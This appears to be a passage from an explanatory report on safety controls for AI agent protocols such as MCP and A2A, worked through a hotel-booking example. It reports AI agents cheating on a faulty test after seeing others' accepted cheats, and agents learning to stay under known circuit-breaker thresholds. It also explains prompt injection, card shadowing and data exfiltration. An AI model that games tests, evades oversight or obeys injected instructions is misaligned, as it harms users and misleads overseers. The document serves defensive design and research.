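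A quarter of the agents in these networks followed the rule every time, but cheating still spread. Their example may even have encouraged it, because honest code failed the test. In a separate experiment, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none did when the record of teammates' attempts was empty.

Warnings worked better. When the 64 honest agents also posted warnings that the test was faulty, cheating reached only 12 percent. In smaller teams where one teammate had cheated, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning and 2 did after two. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20 percent when the record had no labels.

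The most useful finding for someone designing a standard is probably how strongly the system's own approval affected the agents. Every agent had the written rule in its instructions, but many followed the signal about what would be accepted instead. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before then.

Honest agents could not succeed in these experiments because every correct program failed, whereas agents at work can often follow the rules and still finish the job. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, so we can't infer much from the results about how often one would appear by itself. Agents have picked up misbehavior from one another in real incidents too, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that the strength of the effect is unclear, because the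 agents involved were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

### Valid messages and bad conduct

All the cheating agents in Vaid's study used the submission tool correctly, and the record displayed their code in the same format as the other agents' code. A2A would not catch the problem either, because it specifies how to deliver work but does not test it. A supplier's agent could return the cheating program as a correctly formed artifact and mark the task as finished.

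Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum where AI agents write the posts, provides an example from outside the laboratory. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected about a million posts by 148,000 agents from the site's first month. Some agents had begun using mbc-20, a system for trading tokens by publishing posts that contain a short, machine-readable instruction. These posts were regular enough to identify with a simple text search, and they made up 57 percent of the total. On 9 February, agents published 356,389 of them, or 96 percent of that day's posts.

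Other agents treated mbc-20 mint posts as spam. One complained that "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam". The study found 886 posts discussing mbc-20 trading in communities devoted to other subjects, and about a third of these were complaints. This looks like agents defending a norm, but the study does not show that the complaints reduced the spam.

Feng and colleagues also found recurring styles of post in 130 of the 189 communities they examined. It is hard to know how much the agents learned these styles from one another. Nearly two-thirds of posts received no comments, and agents that run on the same model may write alike without any contact. People also set up the agents and can tell them what to post. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), another study of the site, recommends caution in interpreting the site's data, partly because the site is new and has grown fast.

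## Which safety properties a protocol can enforce

Well-formed messages did not keep the agents in Vaid's experiments honest. Some researchers want agent protocols to also carry credentials that show whom an agent works for, what it may do and when its authority ends.

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare agent safety to road safety. Training an AI model to behave well is like teaching people to drive, but roads also need traffic lights and speed cameras. For agents, the equivalents would include IDs, certificates, and ways for people to step in or undo a mistake. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, designed credentials that let a person give an agent limited authority.

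In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) think that AI with the full range of human abilities may first appear as a network of narrower agents that delegate work to one another. MCP and A2A would help such a network form, and the researchers warn that easy connections could make it grow faster than its safeguards. They propose keeping agents in controlled markets, where an operator sets entry conditions and can halt trading.

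### One booking, two agents

Suppose Omar asks his software travel agent to book a hotel in Lisbon. It passes the job to another company's hotel agent. Omar will pay at most $400 and wants the booking made by 6 p.m. or not at all. He cancels the trip while the hotel agent is working, and one of the web pages it reads contains text meant to mislead it.

A protocol can enforce a rule about this booking only if a message or credential carries the rule and someone other than the hotel agent can check it and refuse to go ahead.

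### Proving who an agent is

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) request can include the client's name and version. The example that the MCP project published with its July 2026 release uses the name "my-app". The name is plain text, so any program can send any name.

A2A's Agent Cards can carry better evidence. A card gives the address where the travel agent should send work, so attackers have a reason to forge it. In an attack called shadowing, someone copies a trusted company's card and changes only the address. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains how signing a card prevents this. The hotel agent's company arranges the card's contents in a standard order and spacing, signs the result with a private key, and adds the address of the matching public key. The travel agent arranges the contents in the same way, fetches the public key and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed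 the card since it was signed.

An attacker can still sign a false card with their own key, so the travel agent also has to decide whose keys to trust. Signing is also optional. According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, publishers "may" sign their cards and clients "should" check any signature they find. An attacker can therefore leave the signature off, which puts the travel agent in the same position as Bob with his unsigned email. Requiring signatures would be hard at present. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) counted 65 organizations that publish an Agent Card, but a client that follows the standard could read the cards of only ten.

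If the hotel agent loses Omar's money, he needs a person or company to complain to, and a key alone does not identify one. Chan and colleagues propose linking agents to a legal identity, much as a license plate links a car to its owner. An intermediary could keep the link private and release it for a lawsuit. Tomašev and colleagues would admit only agents whose owners have a verified legal identity, including agents that other agents create.

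### Limits that the user can withdraw

The simplest way to let an agent act for Omar is to give it his login, but then a booking site cannot tell the agent from Omar. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends access tokens that name both the user and the agent.

South and colleagues propose three linked tokens. The company where Omar logs in issues the first, which identifies him, and the second describes the travel agent. Omar signs the third, the delegation token, which contains fingerprints of the other two, the limits he has set, an expiry time and an address where services can check whether he has withdrawn it. A booking site could check that Omar has authorized this agent, until 6 p.m., to book a hotel in Lisbon. The site can refuse if the delegation token is missing, and if someone has raised the limit, Omar's signature no longer matches.

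The token expires without further action from Omar, because the site only has to check the time. Withdrawing the token early works only if the site checks whether it is still valid. A site that checks every ten minutes could accept a booking almost ten minutes after he withdraws the token.

The second agent makes this harder. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for agents, explains that OAuth assumes that a person is present to consent and that authority passes only once, from the user's client to a service. The review found no widely deployed token that records a chain of delegation in a form others can verify. Today the hotel agent would probably act with a copy of Omar's token or with a key that permits far more than one booking. Under South and colleagues' proposal, the hotel agent would translate the limits it received into precise rules, such as one booking in Lisbon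 for at most $400, and send them back for Omar or the travel agent to approve.

They would not rely on an AI model to respect limits written in ordinary language, because it can misread them or be tricked. A model could turn Omar's request into formal rules, which he would review and conventional software would enforce. They prefer rules about resources, such as which folders an agent can open, to rules about tasks, because software can list every folder but not every way of carrying out a task. Omar may still approve rules that misstate his request without noticing the error.

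### Stopping work that has started

At 4:30 p.m. Omar cancels. The travel agent sends A2A's CancelTask message to the hotel agent but cannot see whether the hotel agent has stopped. FIPA's "cancel" had the same weakness. The sample agent in *The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a tutorial on Google's developer forum, answers every cancellation with the error "cancel not supported". This is only demonstration code, and returning an error is better than accepting the message and carrying on, because the travel agent at least learns that it needs another way to stop the booking.

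Withdrawing the delegation token is more dependable, because the booking site can then refuse the hotel agent even if the agent doesn't cooperate. If the hotel agent has passed part of the work to a third agent, someone has to find that agent too. Tomašev and colleagues want systems to track all delegated work so that an overseer can stop all of it and resume it safely after a false alarm.

If the hotel agent made the booking at 4:29, neither measure helps. Chan and colleagues suggest "rollbacks", standard ways to undo an agent's actions, as banks do with fraudulent transactions. Hotels may resist because they could no longer predict how many rooms they had sold. Easy refunds could also make developers and users less careful, since someone else would pay for their mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggest addressing this with insurance that has premiums and deductibles.

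### Spending and rate limits

The $400 limit in Omar's token has the same gap as signed mandates for agent purchases. A faulty agent could make a $400 booking at each of three sites and spend $1,200. Only someone who sees all the payments, such as Omar's card issuer, can keep a running total. South and colleagues recommend that booking services store the card details and enforce a spending limit, instead of users pasting a card number into the agent's instructions and asking it to stay within budget.

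A site can limit how fast an agent acts by counting the requests from its ID, but an operator with 50 IDs gets 50 times the allowance unless the site knows that the IDs share an owner.

In the markets that Tomašev and colleagues propose, automatic "circuit breakers" would respond to warning signs such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents. They could do anything from charging unusually fast agents more to pausing everything that isn't essential. The operator would have to keep the thresholds secret and change them, because capable agents would learn to stay just below a known limit. But circuit breakers depend on all transactions passing through one operator, as all ARPANET traffic passed through the Defense Department's switches, and the open web has no such operator. Tomašev and colleagues also worry that a powerful company, or the agents themselves, could capture the operator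 and use its controls against others.

### Asking a person

The Model Context Protocol specification advises that "there SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a tool call. It leaves the method to each application, and "should" allows exceptions. The server cannot enforce the advice, because it receives the same kind of request whether a person approved the call or the application did so automatically. An official extension lets servers show their own interactive screens inside an AI application. To keep these screens from becoming a loophole, anything a user triggers there goes through the same consent process as an ordinary tool call.

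A2A lets an agent pause a task and ask for a credential or approval. If the hotel agent does this, the travel agent can pause its own task and pass the request on to Omar. According to Ghumare, the pause itself authorizes nothing, and an agent must not assume that a credential it received for one request covers later ones. Omar should send any credential directly to the agent that needs it, because every agent in between could read it. But the hotel agent still decides whether to pause, so Omar can be sure of being asked only if the booking site or card issuer contacts him itself.

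People also approve things carelessly. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which users who see too many requests stop reading them. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) argues that agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people often cannot supervise them in real time and need to set limits in advance. Omar could sensibly approve the final booking, but not every page the hotel agent opens beforehand.

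### Labels on tools

MCP lets a server label each of its tools to indicate whether the tool only reads data, whether it can destroy data, whether calling it twice has the same effect as calling it once, and whether it reaches outside systems. The host is supposed to assume the worst about a tool without labels.

A dishonest server can label a tool that deletes files as "read-only", so MCP's rules require clients to treat labels as untrusted unless they trust the server. When the maintainers were considering the labels, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use information it can't trust. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) project, that depends on the server. A company that runs its own servers can let agents use "read-only" tools without asking and require approval for "destructive" ones, while labels from an unknown server serve only to inform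 the user.

*MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Vaughan, 2026) gives the example of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which uses the labels to decide when to ask for approval. A sandbox, an environment that restricts what the agent can access on the computer, enforces the limits. A false label might therefore let an attacker avoid a confirmation prompt but not get past the sandbox.

In March 2026 many servers did not use the labels, and no MCP client showed them to users in its approval requests. According to the maintainers, the closest equivalent in a real product was the read-only mode of GitHub's MCP server, which only about 17 percent of that server's users turned on. Developers had proposed five additions, including labels for secret data and unsafe output. The maintainers suggested asking whether each one would still be useful if some servers set it incorrectly, which is a good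 test for any safety field in a protocol. If a label works only when it is true, they think access controls or the software that runs the tool should enforce the rule instead.

### Records and intentions

A2A gives every task an identifier, so the two companies can match their records of Omar's booking. But as the Agentic AI Foundation acknowledges, the protocol does not cover what the hotel agent does inside its own system, so the agent's log is only its operator's account of what happened.

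Tomašev and colleagues propose ledgers that let people add entries but never change them. Each entry would contain a fingerprint of the one before, so if anyone altered an old entry, the fingerprint in the next one would no longer match. This protects entries once they are written, but it doesn't prevent the hotel agent from recording something false or leaving something out. Both are easier to catch if the booking site keeps records too.

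No message can prove that the hotel agent means well. FIPA tried to define messages by what the sender believed, and nobody could check that either. To deter bad conduct, Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent put down a deposit before taking on a risky job and lose it if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently. The overseer would have to judge correctly and resist manipulation, which they recognize as a security problem of its own.

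### When the web page misleads the agent

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its user's instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the parts it should obey from the rest. An attacker puts instructions in a web page, email or calendar entry that an agent will read. Instructions on a page the hotel agent reads might direct it to choose a particular hotel or send Omar's passport number to an outside address. The agent's credentials would remain valid throughout the attack.

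The danger depends on which tools an agent can use together. The programmer Simon Willison warned of a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can leak data even if each tool is harmless by itself. Researchers demonstrated this with a malicious calendar entry, an MCP calendar server and a tool that runs code. Users often combine tools from several servers, so a label on one tool cannot show the risk. A host could detect the combination and require approval for outgoing messages once the agent has read an outside page.

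The table shows what could go wrong with Omar's booking and who could prevent it.

| Problem | What can stop it | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| An impostor takes the job | Signed Agent Card | Travel agent, by accepting only keys it trusts |
| The hotel agent books a $900 suite | Spending limit | Booking site or card issuer |
| It books two hotels at $300 each | Running total | Card issuer |
| It books at 7 p.m. | Expiry time | Booking site |
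| It ignores the cancellation | Withdrawn token | Booking site, by checking before it accepts |
| It books just before Omar cancels | Refund terms | Hotel |
| The page steers it to a bad $380 hotel | Omar's approval of the final choice | Omar, if he notices |
| The page gets it to send out his passport number | Withholding the number, or blocking outgoing messages | Travel agent or the hotel agent's operator |

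### Harm within the rules

Critics can fairly object that these controls miss much of what can go wrong, since a bad $380 hotel is within every limit Omar set. But the spending limit still caps his loss at $400 if an attacker fools the hotel agent, whereas an attacker who fools an agent with his full card details could empty his account.

The objection is stronger when many agents cause harm together. If 500 agents each reserve a refundable room for an undecided user, a small town's hotels could be fully booked but half empty on the night, even though each agent acted within its authority. Limiting one agent's authority cannot address this, but market-wide measures could, such as the charges Tomašev and colleagues propose for behavior that burdens others.

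### Privacy and access

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that linking agents to people could expose users to harassment and discourage whistleblowers. South and colleagues add that if agents log in through a company such as Google, that company could track which services each person's agents use. They suggest giving each site a different pseudonym for the same user, or using credentials that reveal only the necessary facts. A booking site could then learn that an agent acts for a real person with a valid payment method without learning the person's name.

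*Who Owns This Agent* (2026) proposes tracing agents only after something goes wrong. Someone dealing with a troublesome agent would put a distinctive marker, called a canary, into the text it reads. The company that provides the agent could then search its records for the marker and find the account responsible. In tests on real agents, simple markers worked almost perfectly when the owner wasn't trying to hide. Markers based on meaning, which survive paraphrasing, held up even when owners tried to remove them. The method doesn't need a universal register, but it depends on the company's cooperation, and an agent run on someone's own computer may leave no company records to search.

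Requiring agents to carry identity credentials could also shut out people who can't get them, as critics of cryptographic signatures for web bots have argued. The case for a requirement is strongest for payments, since banks already verify their customers' identities, and weakest for reading a public page. Chan and colleagues think that linking agents to legal identities won't suit every use.

### Empty formalities

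A safety field can become a formality. TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies but, as Chan and colleagues recount, often did no checks. One researcher found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it, probably because dubious sites had more to gain from a seal. In a milder example, many email domains publish a DMARC policy of "none".

Protocol fields differ in whether anyone has the means and a reason to check them. A booking site has both, because it can compare an expiry time with the clock and may have to refund a booking made without authority. But anyone can label a tool "read-only", and the server's owner loses nothing if the label is false.

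Some safety properties also depend on adoption. Chan and colleagues point out that a company benefits from approval steps and ways to undo mistakes even if nobody else has them, while agent IDs help only when others recognize them. In the earlier example of a market of 100 firms, approval steps would benefit the first firm to adopt them, but IDs would need to reach critical mass.

### Protocol or program

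The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project recommends network controls or a sandbox, not a label, for anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool cannot leak data. This is good advice for software that a company runs itself. A sandbox can stop a misled agent from sending out a passport number. So can a system such as CaMeL, cited by Tomašev and colleagues, which uses a separate program to control where data may go, even after an attacker has fooled the model.

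But Omar and his travel agent cannot put another company's hotel agent in a sandbox. They can only limit the information and authority they give it, and the booking site can enforce a limit only if a credential specifies that limit. In a medical example from South and colleagues, a doctor's AI agent logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's credentials, and the portal treats it as if it could use everything there. The agent reads only text, so it misses a specialist's video and gives an incomplete diagnosis. If its credential had listed that limitation, the portal could have prompted a person to watch the video.

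### The missing tests

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether signed cards, tool labels or delegation tokens reduce harm. Chan and colleagues offer proposals without experiments, as do Tomašev and colleagues, who note that many of their measures still need to be developed. South and colleagues describe a design and its trade-offs but report no trial. The tests of canaries measured how well canaries identify an agent's owner, but not whether owners behave better when they can be traced.

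The closest evidence is that attacks on shopping agents left signed mandates valid, which is consistent with the example of the bad $380 hotel. Researchers could test limits fairly simply by giving the same agents the same bookings and misleading pages, with and without a spending cap and an expiry time that the booking site enforces, and comparing how much money users lose.
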